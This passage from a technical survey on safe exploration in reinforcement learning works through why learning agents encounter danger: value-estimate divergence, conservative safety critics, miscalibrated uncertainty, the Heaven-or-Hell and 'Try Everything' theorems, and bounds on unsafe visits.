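where $D$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the network is. For $D = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this falls below 100% only after about 330,000 samples. Neither theorem limits the number of catastrophes.

Forgetting may not explain all the repeated failures. Lipton and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, training the Q-network on catastrophes more often than random sampling would, but this network did no better than the ordinary one. The extra training should have helped if the only problem were that crashes disappear from the data. They conclude that the agent also needs to learn about the states before a crash.

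Later work has adopted the memory for danger more than it has studied forgetting. Gao and colleagues cite the 2016 finding and use a similar memory, but they measure underestimation and do not test whether the network forgets. Their memory holds unsafe states from the previous version of the policy, and they limit how far each update can change the policy so that these states stay relevant. An older danger could therefore drop out of the memory when the policy moves away from it, and be missing if the policy later returns.

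### Errors that grow with training

Q-learning updates one estimate using another, which is called bootstrapping. If the agent bootstraps with a function approximator and off-policy data (data from a policy other than the one it is evaluating), its estimates can diverge. Lipton and colleagues cite researchers who noticed this in the mid-1990s.

Suppose coasting in state A takes the car to state B, where coasting again leads straight to a crash with a cost of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that always coasts has a true cost of 0.99 in A and 1 in B. A very simple approximator estimates these costs as $\theta$ and $2\theta$. The data come from a cautious driver who coasts in A but always brakes in B, so they never show what coasting in B does. With a step size of 0.1, each update is

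$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 0.1\,(0.99 \times 2\theta - \theta) = 1.098\,\theta$$

The update is meant to move the estimate for A closer to the estimate for B, but both depend on $\theta$, so the estimate for B moves away twice as fast. If $\theta$ starts at −0.01, a small error, it reaches about −115 after 100 updates. The estimated cost of coasting in B is then about −230, so an action that always causes a crash looks very attractive.

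This requires all three ingredients. With a table, the estimate for B would stay at its initial value, which is wrong but would not get worse. If the agent used the final outcome instead of bootstrapping, its target in A would be 0.99 and $\theta$ would converge to that value. If it collected its own data, it would also coast in B and learn from the crash. With one update in each state in turn, $\theta$ would then settle at around 0.6, giving estimated costs of about 0.6 and 1.2. These estimates are inaccurate but do indicate the danger, though the agent has to crash to learn them.

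A designer can prevent the explosion by limiting estimates to between 0 and 1. In this example, $\theta$ would then shrink towards zero, and coasting in B would look completely safe. *Don't Trade Off Safety* warns of a similar but less extreme effect in real methods, where off-policy data can make cost estimates too low and bootstrapping can build this error up into a large bias.

### Overestimating danger on purpose

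An agent can guard against underestimating danger by aiming to overestimate it. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a "safety critic", a network that estimates the probability that an action will lead to a failure. The agent's only safety information is a signal that a failure has happened. During training, an extra term raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. The critic therefore tends to overestimate the danger of unfamiliar actions.

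Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks that action's estimate against a threshold. If the estimate is above the threshold, it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The designers choose an acceptable failure probability per episode, $\chi$, and the threshold for a single action is $(1-\gamma)$ times the difference between $\chi$ and the recent failure rate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\chi = 0.03$ and no recent failures, the threshold is 0.0003.

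Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of each new policy is at most

$$\chi + u + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\, m\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right)$$

Here $u$ is the error from estimating the recent failure rate from a sample, and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates danger. The fraction inside the brackets accounts for the change in policy, where $\delta$ limits the size of each update and $m$ is the largest effect that the new policy's next action has on the failure probability in any state. Overestimation helps because a larger $\Delta$ lowers the bound.

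In the experiments, $\gamma$ was 0.99 and $\delta$ was 0.01, which makes this fraction about $14m$. The only limit on $m$ known in advance is 2, so the fraction could be as large as 28. The factor in front of the brackets turns this into 2,800, although a probability cannot exceed 1. To cancel a fraction of 28, the critic would have to overestimate by 28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a low failure rate in these experiments. Under another theorem, if $\chi$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total number of failures over $T$ steps grows at most as $\sqrt{SAT}$. Quadrupling the experience would then at most about double the failures, but the bound never stops growing.

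In the five simulated test tasks, the agent steered a point or a car around traps, pushed a block with a robot arm in two ways, or walked on four legs. The method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and usually earned as much reward. A lower $\chi$ meant fewer failures but slower learning. Even with $\chi = 0$, the agent had "quite a few failures", although the average rate fell quickly after about 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each.

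Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the network's large errors early in training, which their theorems do not fully account for. When $\chi$ is zero, the threshold for an action is at most zero, so the agent usually has to take the action with the lowest estimate. If the critic is still untrained, that action may be no safer than any other.

Network error probably does not fully explain the failures, because an agent using a table would also start with no information about which actions lead to failure. In one car task, the agent received 1,000 states before training, each marked as inside or outside a trap. The number of failures dropped significantly, although the network was no more powerful than before. According to the paper, an agent whose only information is the failure signal has to fail a few times. That would be true however accurate its approximator was.

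### When the error bars are wrong

An agent could protect itself from bad estimates if it could estimate the size of their errors. A common method is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. According to *UNIQ* (2026), the networks in an ensemble tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, but the scale of the disagreement depends on the task.

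Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured how much this matters for a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. The simulator has five predictors, and training penalizes the policy for entering situations where they disagree, because the simulator may be wrong there. The predictors did disagree more where the errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for predictions 100 steps ahead. But only 4.6% of the errors fell within one stated standard deviation, compared with 68% for a correct estimate. If the errors were normally distributed, their true spread would be about 17 times the stated one. For the car, this would be like claiming a stopping distance accurate to 0.1 m when the typical error is 1.7 m.

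This is partly because the program feeds the average of the five predictions back to every predictor at each step, which keeps the predictions close together even as their shared error grows. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. Rescaling the error bars separately for each prediction length brought it to about 68%, but did not correct the share within two standard deviations, so the rarer large errors remained a problem. The test covers only one robot and one gait, and Singh did not train a policy, so it does not show how many accidents such errors would cause.

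An agent may also predict risks that do not exist. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) examined networks that predict the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of an average, which should let an agent choose the less risky action. To find the true distributions in three simple video games, Prasad restarted the game from each tested state 2,000 times per action. Of the largest differences in risk that the networks predicted between two actions, 40% to 95% were false, depending on the game and the algorithm. In some states of one game, the player had already lost the ball and every continuation gave the same return, but the network still predicted a difference in risk.

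These false differences can lead to worse choices. In the game Breakout, one type of network identified the safer action in 81% of the states where it estimated the most risk, compared with 44% for an agent that chose the higher average return. In Seaquest, the network was right in only 34% of such states, compared with 63% for the agent. Prasad found no way to tell from the network alone which case applied. Ensembles reduced the number of false differences but did not make the estimates reliable.

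In a simple corridor task where the agent could see the size of each gamble, the same type of network chose the safer action at least 99% of the time. A network can therefore learn risk if its observations and training make the risk clear enough. If they don't, a safety filter that relies on the network's uncertainty to block dangerous actions has the same weakness. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that such a filter may let through unsafe situations outside its data if it measures uncertainty poorly.

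### Can approximation prevent crashes?

Function approximation also has a safety benefit, because an agent can learn from one crash that many similar states are dangerous. Suppose a car doing 10 m/s starts braking 8 m from a wall and crashes. A table that records distance to the nearest millimetre has 8,000 entries for closer states at that speed, and the crash changes none of them. An approximator can raise the estimated danger in all of them at once, and at 9 m, where a crash is also unavoidable. Without this generalization, an agent might have to crash from each state separately to learn that it is dangerous.

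This has experimental support. In *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*, Fan and Li (2019) used a learned estimate of future safety costs to guide exploration in a simulated walking task, and they report significantly fewer falls during training. The methods that use intrinsic fear and a memory of unsafe states rely on the same benefit. But in complex tasks, Fan and Li first gave the agent one mostly safe run so that it would not settle on a wrong estimate too quickly.

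A function approximator generalizes from safe outcomes as readily as from crashes. After a safe stop from 10.5 m, it may rate 9.5 m as almost equally safe, although a crash from there is unavoidable. Whether approximation makes the car safer or more dangerous therefore depends on which examples the agent has and on what its designers built in. A calibrated model, whose error bounds contain the truth with a known probability, would limit such mistakes, but an ordinary network does not provide such bounds.

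It helps if the car's designers build into the approximator the simple fact that, at a given speed, more room never makes stopping harder. If the car then stops safely from 10.5 m, the agent infers only that greater distances are safe too. If the car crashes from 8 m, the agent infers only that shorter distances also lead to a crash. The distances in between remain unknown, and the agent can avoid them by braking at 10.5 m or earlier.

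## Can it be proved that an agent without prior knowledge must take the risk?

An agent that doesn't know even simple facts about its task is worse off than the car, and researchers have proved by how much. The simplest proof uses only two tiny environments and one line of arithmetic.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The example goes back to Marcus Hutter's 2000 technical report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

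In world A, action 1 earns a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and action 2 earns 0. In world B it is the other way round. The agent takes action 1 with some probability $p$, which is the same in both worlds because the agent has seen nothing yet. Over $T$ steps, its expected losses compared with the best policy are

$$R_A = (1-p)\,T, \qquad R_B = p\,T, \qquad R_A + R_B = T$$

The losses add up to $T$, so every rule loses at least $T/2$, half of the attainable reward, in at least one of the two worlds. An agent that tosses a coin loses exactly half in each, and an agent that always takes the same action loses everything in one. A better learning algorithm can't help, because the agent's choices no longer matter by the time it has any data.

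The same arithmetic applies to safety. If Hell is an unsafe state, the agent enters it with probability $1-p$ in world A and $p$ in world B, so in one of them the probability is at least 1/2. No agent can therefore be guaranteed to avoid Hell in both worlds, although one that always takes action 1 avoids it in world A. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes more generally that no algorithm can be guaranteed to avoid traps in an arbitrary environment.

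### Adding a safe action

Many real agents can also wait. Suppose there is a third, safe action, which the agent knows will give a reward of 0.5 for as long as it keeps taking it. The agent can switch to action 1 or 2 at any time, but waiting reveals nothing about them. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the agent eventually leaves the safe action for action 1 or for action 2, and let $p_0$ be the probability that it never leaves. These probabilities are again the same in both worlds.

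The agent ends up in Hell with probability $p_2$ in world A and $p_1$ in world B. To be certain of avoiding Hell in both worlds, it must always take the safe action and earn 0.5 forever, although 1 was available. To be certain of reaching Heaven in world A, it must take action 1, which leads straight to Hell in world B. The agent therefore cannot guarantee both safety and optimality.

The agent's long-run average reward is $p_1 + p_0/2$ in world A and $p_2 + p_0/2$ in world B. These two averages always add up to 1, so no rule can guarantee an average above 0.5. An agent that always takes the safe action gets 0.5 without any risk, so no other rule has a better worst case here.

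Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a similar result for an agent that knows slightly more. In each round it sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward of at most 1 but with no lower limit. It knows that acting gives a positive reward for one familiar input, and that this reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that input. Suppose that $L = 1$, there are 1,000 rounds, and every input is 1,000 away from the familiar one. The reward for acting might always be 1, or it might always be −999. An agent that never acts loses 1,000 in missed reward in the first case, and an agent that acts even once loses at least 999 in the second. Averaged over the two cases, the loss is at least 499.5 whatever the agent does. In the theorem, the distance grows with the number of rounds, so the minimum average loss grows in proportion to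 the number of rounds. Knowing $L$ would help if some inputs were closer to the familiar one.

### What it means to be optimal in the end

Under these arguments, the agent still has a fair chance of survival. A theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, comes closer to showing that destruction is certain, but covers only agents that meet a particular standard of performance.

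The theorem allows far more environments than Markov decision processes. Here an environment is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the entire history so far, provided that a program can compute these probabilities. Nothing ever resets the agent. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy at step $t$ is rescaled to the same range. With a constant discount factor it is

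$$V^\pi_t = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\big]$$

Let $V^*_t$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point on. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards:

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap $V^*_t - V^\pi_t$ tends to zero. For agents and environments that involve chance, this must hold with probability 1.
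- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far tends to zero.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, and the agent takes the worse one on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, so the average gap tends to zero, which is consistent with the weak standard. The agent fails the strong standard because the gap is at least $1-\gamma$ at each of those steps, however late they come.

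Both standards compare the agent with the best it could do from where it is now. An agent in Hell therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is unavoidable when environments contain traps. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* similarly defends counting the wrong choice between Heaven and Hell as one error rather than as the loss of all later reward. It argues that one shouldn't blame an agent too much for a single decision it had too little information to get right.

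This leniency makes the standards achievable. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), by the same three researchers, presents an agent that meets the strong standard in all computable environments, as long as it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Leike and colleagues proved a related property for Thompson sampling: its expected gap tends to zero. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim, 2026) describes an agent whose gap eventually falls to within a chosen $\varepsilon$ without using a model of its environment.

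### Why the agent has to try everything

The theorem assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, the maximum. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this assumption "No Heaven". Formally, the limit superior of $V^\pi_t$ is below 1 with probability 1. The agent can still receive the maximal reward now and then. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a hundred steps of reward 1 followed by rewards of 0 give a value of only 0.63, and a reward of 1 on nine steps out of ten keeps the value at about 0.9.

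The central step in the proof is the "Try Everything" lemma. It applies to any situation that a program can recognize from the history and that recurs forever. For any computable plan and any number of steps $m$, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that plan for $m$ steps from that situation infinitely often.

For example, a delivery robot comes to a railway line every day. It could cross, but there is nothing of use on the other side, and each crossing carries a 1% chance that a train destroys it. Suppose the robot crosses five times and then never again, although it keeps coming to the line. The proof shows that such a robot can't be strongly asymptotically optimal:

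1. Imagine another environment that is identical to the real one until the robot crosses for the sixth time. From then on, every reward is 1.
2. The robot never makes a sixth crossing, so it has the same experiences in both environments and acts the same way in both.
3. In the real environment, its value eventually stays below 1 by some fixed margin, because there is no Heaven. Its value in the imagined environment then stays below 1 by the same margin.
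4. But in the imagined environment, crossing has a value of 1 every time the robot stands at the line. The gap between the robot's value and the best possible one therefore exceeds a fixed amount infinitely often.
5. A program can compute the imagined environment, so the robot fails the standard there.

The same reasoning rules out any other finite number of crossings. The result extends to longer plans by induction. If the agent follows the first $m-1$ steps of a plan infinitely often but completes the plan only finitely often, then it repeatedly comes within one step of an imagined Heaven and does not take that step.

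Lattimore and Hutter had used a similar construction to show that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. In their example, moving up gives a reward of 1/2 and moving down gives 0, so to be optimal, an agent must eventually stop making long unbroken runs of downward moves. But in another environment that has looked the same so far, a long enough run unlocks a reward of 1 for every later move down. An agent that has stopped making long runs never finds this reward, and its value stays at least 1/4 below the best. An agent that acts partly at random can avoid this dilemma, because its probability of starting a run can shrink to zero without it ever giving up runs altogether, much like the $0.9/n$ exploration schedule described earlier.

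### From endless trials to destruction

An event is "accessible infinitely often" if some recognizable situation recurs forever and some computable plan of fixed length $k$, started from that situation, causes the event with probability at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Otherwise, the event "becomes inaccessible".

If destruction is accessible infinitely often, then by the lemma the agent follows the destructive plan again and again. Each attempt leaves it intact with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, so

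$$\Pr(\text{the agent survives } n \text{ attempts}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n \to 0$$

For the robot at the railway line, $\varepsilon = 0.01$. It survives 100 crossings with probability 37%, 500 with probability 0.7% and 1,000 with probability 0.004%.

If the true environment satisfies No Heaven and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, which means the dangerous situation no longer makes up a positive fraction of all steps.

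The theorem applies to every event, not just destruction. It gives no time limit, so the event may take longer than the lifetime of any real machine. It also doesn't imply that the agent is certain to destroy itself. Its destruction may instead become inaccessible, in which case Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the agent "incapacitated", which explains that word in their title.

"Inaccessible" also doesn't mean impossible. Suppose the railway gets safer, so that a train destroys the robot with probability 1/4 on the first crossing, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on. The chance of surviving all of these crossings is

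$$\Big(1-\tfrac14\Big)\Big(1-\tfrac19\Big)\Big(1-\tfrac1{16}\Big)\cdots = \tfrac12$$

No fixed $\varepsilon$ exists, so destruction on the line counts as inaccessible. The robot can keep crossing forever and, with probability 1/2, never be destroyed or disabled.

The lemma covers only situations that keep recurring, but short versions of the result leave out such conditions. For example, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) write in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that to learn an optimal policy an agent must eventually explore every finite sequence of actions, including irrecoverable ones. This can't be literally true, because an agent that destroys itself with one sequence can't try the rest.

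Cohen, Catt and Hutter also ran a small experiment with three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, one of which used Thompson sampling. Each cell in a 10 by 10 grid held a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents explored until they fell into traps.

### How strong are the premises?

The theorem's standard, asymptotic optimality, requires an agent to perform well in every computable environment, including those in which crossing a railway line for the millionth time brings an enormous reward. Nobody who builds delivery robots expects this of them. Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality should be taken with "a grain of salt", because it forces an agent to explore all traps in case they contain hidden treasure. One of the three researchers who proved the theorem recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high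 enough. He never tried, which most people would call good judgement, but an agent that likewise passes up a dangerous test that might bring a great reward fails the standard.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic program can meet even the weak standard in every deterministic computable environment. Their short proof uses an environment that runs a copy of the program to compute its next action, then rewards only the other action. Randomized programs may escape this argument, but the theorem still describes idealized agents, not the software in today's robots. Lattimore and Hutter defend the generality by arguing that the real world is not a small Markov decision process with fully visible states. If the result covered only such processes, one could still hope that the problem would go away as AI advances.

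The No Heaven assumption seems mild, since few real tasks give the maximum reward forever. Designers could try to violate it by giving the agent near-maximal rewards whatever it does. The agent could then stop exploring, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter say this basically amounts to freezing its policy. They add that the existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even when the assumption fails.

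Ebtekar and Cohen use a related idea to make an agent cautious. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that rewards as low as $-L$ are possible. Suppose $L = 99$, the agent's current value is 0.9, and a new plan would raise that value to 1 unless the plan leads to a reward of −99 forever. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to that outcome, the plan is worth $1 - 100q$, so the agent rejects it if $q$ is above 0.001. The agent leaves exploration to a mentor, and as a trade-off it is not guaranteed to be optimal in every environment.

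The remaining premise is that the agent can still bring about its own destruction. If a fence keeps the robot off the railway line, being hit by a train is inaccessible from the start, and the theorem holds without harm to anyone. Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that an advanced agent in the real world would lose a great deal of ability if it had no way to destroy itself, since people can harm themselves even with a pen. They accept that this isn't true of a chess program. It probably isn't true of most warehouse robots either, because a robot can do its job well without being able to drive off the loading dock.

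### Worlds that forgive mistakes

Plaut and colleagues sort the ways around Heaven or Hell into three groups: assuming that the agent can recover from every error, giving it prior knowledge, and letting it ask for help. Assuming recovery is the most common choice, and it narrows the class of environments in which the agent has to do well.

A small class of environments is not enough, because the class in Heaven or Hell has only two. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proves that if some policy achieves the best long-run average reward in every environment of a class, then so does a Bayesian agent that starts by giving each environment some probability. Such policies exist for Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get back to every state. This class is much larger than the one in Heaven or Hell, but none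 of its environments contains a trap.

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, call an environment "recoverable" if the best long-run average reward is still achievable after any finite sequence of actions. Recoverability is enough for an agent to get as close as it likes to the best average infinitely often, but its average may fall again in between. The average can settle at the best level if recovery is also fast, meaning that the reward lost in recovering from $k$ wrong actions grows more slowly than $k$. Ryabko and Hutter call such environments "value-stable" and prove that, for any countable class of them, a single policy can succeed in every environment in the class.

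An example shows why speed matters. Action $a$ always gives a reward of 1. Action $b$ gives 0, but in some environments it gives 2 once the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has taken $a$ in total. No mistake here is permanent. But after 1,000 uses of $a$, the agent needs 1,001 uses of $b$ to test for the higher reward, and by then its average reward has dropped to 1/2. If the agent keeps testing, its average repeatedly falls to 1/2 or below in the environment where $b$ always gives 0. If it stops, it may never discover the reward of 2.

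Discounting can make the assumption even stricter. Leike and colleagues require that the value lost through earlier mistakes tend to zero as time passes. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, a mistake that takes 100 steps to undo always loses up to 63% of the value, no matter when it happens. They note that under such discounting, even tasks in which the agent can always undo its mistakes may not meet the requirement.

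Ryabko and Hutter also consider the case where some mistakes are permanent. Under a modified form of value-stability, an agent can secure the average reward that remains attainable after the worst possible finite sequence of actions. In Heaven or Hell this is 0, so the agent is guaranteed nothing. If the worst trap in an environment still allows an average of 0.3, the agent is guaranteed 0.3.

All these results concern reward, so an environment in which a mechanic repairs the car after every crash also counts as forgiving. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, most methods with performance guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter add that assuming every mistake is recoverable is riskier than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse with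 real noise, but one designed on the assumption that it can always recover may fail catastrophically when it can't.

### An agent that stops exploring

Another option is to drop the requirement that the agent be optimal in every environment. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each environment it considers possible, updates these probabilities as it learns, and takes the actions with the highest expected value. The best-known version, Hutter's AIXI, considers all computable environments and gives simpler ones higher starting probabilities. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) stresses that AIXI is optimal on average over these environments but not in every one, and that it stops exploring once it is certain enough.

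Cohen, Catt and Hutter illustrate this with a small example. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or else it pays 0 forever. The agent believes with probability 1/2 that it never pays, and gives each step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the probability

$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

which is 1/4 for $i = 0$, 1/12 for $i = 1$ and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

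If the agent always takes action 0, its value is 0.5. Suppose it tries action 1 once, at step 0. With probability 1/4 it gets 1 and continues to do so forever. Otherwise it gets 0 and goes back to action 0. The value of this policy is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

Exploring once is therefore better than never exploring. But suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every $i$ up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Even if we assume that in all the other cases the next try would bring a reward of 1 forever, trying again is worth at most

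$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

This is less than 0.5, and action 0 gives the agent no information that could change its choice, so it never explores again. By the same formula, a failed try at step 9 would already be enough to end exploration.

Because the agent has stopped trying action 1, it will never find out if that action starts to give reward at step 1,000, and from then on it will get half the reward it could have had. The agent estimates the chance that action 1 would ever give reward at 1 in 103. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this behaviour reasonable given their theorem.

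An agent that explores less can still be unsafe. In the three-action version of Heaven or Hell, a Bayesian agent leaves the safe action as soon as it gives one of the others more than a 50% chance of leading to Heaven, even if that means accepting a 49% chance of Hell. Ebtekar and Cohen note that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them depends on its initial probabilities. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI explores too little to ever correct the bias in these probabilities, and that some choices of initial probabilities make it misbehave drastically.

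*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions the usual remedy of adding more exploration, for example through Thompson sampling. This can restore asymptotic optimality, but it is dangerous because the agent again has to try everything.

### Consequences for the three-step argument

Neither proof depends on continuous states or function approximators. Heaven or Hell has three states and two actions, so its values would fit in a small table, and the theorem about asymptotically optimal agents does not limit their memory or computing power. The second step of the common argument is therefore unnecessary. Approximation errors can add to the risk, but an agent with a perfect function approximator would face the same choice between Heaven and Hell.

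The first step, that learning an optimal policy takes unlimited experience, has a parallel in the Try Everything lemma. Q-learning needs endless trials because outcomes are random, but under the lemma an agent needs them even when outcomes aren't random, because it can't rule out that the sixth crossing will differ from the first five. Here too, designers can settle for a weaker guarantee.

The proofs show that an agent without prior knowledge cannot guarantee both safety and a good result in every possible world. They do not apply once the agent knows enough to rule out the worlds where the two conflict. The guaranteed minimum for the car's brakes rules out those worlds. It also gives the car a safe action it can learn from, unlike waiting in the three-action problem.

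## How many unsafe visits does learning take?

An agent without prior knowledge cannot be certain of avoiding danger, but it may not have to keep encountering danger throughout learning. If every run of the task starts afresh, with someone repairing the car after each crash, the agent can learn from its unsafe visits to avoid later ones. The number of unsafe visits it makes before then depends largely on how easily it can recognize danger.

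### Danger that is hard to detect

Xiong and colleagues study finite tasks in which the agent doesn't know the cost $c(s)$ of any state at the start and gets only a noisy reading of it on each visit. With $\tau$ as the safety limit, they define the violation over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps as

$$C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\{0,\; c(s_h^k) - \tau\}$$

where $s_h^k$ is the state at step $h$ of episode $k$. With a limit of 0.5, two visits to a state that costs 0.9 and one to a state that costs 0.2 give a violation of 0.8. The cheap visit doesn't offset the others.

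Let $T = KH$ be the total number of steps. Xiong and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's expected regret is at most $HK/24$ on every task, then its expected violation on some task is at least of order $\sqrt{ST}$. Regret is again relative to the best safe policy.

The proof uses a family of tasks that look almost the same. In the first third of each episode, the agent makes choices that lead it to one of $n$ end states, where it stays for the remaining $H' = 2H/3$ steps. The limit is 1/2. End state 1 costs exactly 1/2, so it is safe, but it pays nothing. All the others pay 1 per step. In the base task, each of these costs $1/2 + \Delta$, slightly over the limit. In each variant, one of them costs only 1/2 and is therefore safe too. The argument has five steps:

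1. In the base task, there is at least one paying end state that the agent visits in no more than $K/(n-1)$ episodes on average. Take the variant in which this end state is safe.
2. To tell the two tasks apart, the agent needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ readings of that state's cost. If $\Delta = \sqrt{(n-1)/(4KH')}$, it gets only about a quarter as many.
3. The agent must therefore behave similarly in both tasks. Consider the probability that it picks end state 1 in at most half of the episodes of the base task, and the probability that it picks end state 1 in more than half of the episodes of the variant. Together they come to at least $1/(2e)$, or about 0.184.
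4. In the variant, picking end state 1 in more than half of the episodes loses at least $KH'/2$ in reward. The condition on regret limits the probability of this to 1/8.
5. In the base task, the agent therefore spends at least half of its episodes in unsafe end states with probability at least 0.184 − 0.125, or 0.059. Its expected violation is at least $0.059 \times KH'\Delta/2$, which is of order $\sqrt{ST}$.

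The condition on regret is essential because without it, an agent could stay within the limit in all of these tasks by always going to end state 1, where it would earn nothing.

Suppose the agent makes ten choices between two branches, so there are 1,024 end states, and it runs for a million episodes of 30 steps. Then $\Delta$ is about 0.0036, and the expected violation is at least 2,100. This comes from at least 590,000 unsafe steps, each only 0.0036 over the limit. If the costs represented speeds from 0 to 100 km/h, the agent would be driving at 50.4 km/h where the limit is 50. For a run 100 times as long, the minimum violation is ten times as large, but the proof then uses a different task, in which each unsafe step exceeds the limit by a tenth as much. Because the unsafe steps are barely over the limit, the theorem doesn't imply that an agent must keep making severe mistakes, such as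 driving a car into a wall.

### An algorithm that matches the bound

Xiong and colleagues also present an algorithm, SUCBVI, that is optimistic about danger. It treats a state as safe until the readings show with high confidence that the cost is over the limit, and it assumes that an action can lead only to states it has led to before. Before each episode, it uses these estimates to find the doomed states by working backwards, with the recursion given earlier for the car. It then follows the policy that looks most rewarding among those that look safe. With high probability, its violation is at most, leaving out constants and logarithms,

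$$\sqrt{ST} + S^2AH^2$$

The first term comes from noise, because the agent keeps visiting an unsafe state until it has enough readings to reject it. The second comes from surprises, when an action leads to a next state that it hasn't led to before from the same state and step. There are $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step, each with at most $S$ possible next states, so at most $S^2AH$ episodes can contain a surprise. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the agent spends the whole of each such episode in unsafe states.

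The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in $S$ and $T$, but only in very long runs. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, the second term is 16 million, and the first term exceeds it only after about 2.6 trillion steps.

The result is better if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some gap $g$. Surprises aside, the algorithm then visits each unsafe state at most

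$$\frac{8\,\ln(SK/\delta)}{g^2}$$

times, where $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. With $g = 0.5$, 100 states, a million episodes and 95% confidence, this is about 685 visits per unsafe state. A million times as many episodes raises it only to about 1,130. In the bound on violation, $S/g$ replaces $\sqrt{ST}$, so the total stops growing with $T$ except for a logarithm. A finite task that has any unsafe states always has such a gap, because one of them exceeds the limit by the least. The growth with $\sqrt{T}$ therefore appears only if one picks a harder task for each longer run.

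Even 685 visits would be far too many if each were a crash. The number is so high because the proof allows the noise in a reading to have a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of costs. A car with a working bump sensor needs only one collision to know that it has collided. Surprises would still occur with such a sensor, but if each action has one certain outcome, the example above can have at most 8,000 episodes with a surprise, down from 800,000, and many of those surprises will be harmless.

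Avoiding danger can also slow learning. In another construction, an unsafe shortcut gives slightly more reward than any safe route. An agent with no safety limit soon finds that the shortcut is best and never has to compare the safe routes. An agent that mostly stays off the shortcut has to find the best of many nearly identical safe routes, and its regret must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{HST}$.

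### Finding every unsafe action

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) assumes that after each action the agent receives a signal, which is 1 if something unsafe occurred and 0 otherwise. In the strict version of the problem, a safe action never produces a 1, so a single 1 proves that an action is unsafe.

In the simplest case, an agent chooses among several machines, some of which can cause damage, and discards any machine that does. If an unsafe machine causes damage with probability $\mu$ per use, the agent uses it $1/\mu$ times on average before discarding it. Suppose three of ten machines each cause damage in 10% of uses. The agent uses these three about 30 times in total, on average, before discarding them all. If it picks at random among the machines it still has, it finds all three within about 127 rounds on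 average. It suffers damage exactly three times, once from each unsafe machine.

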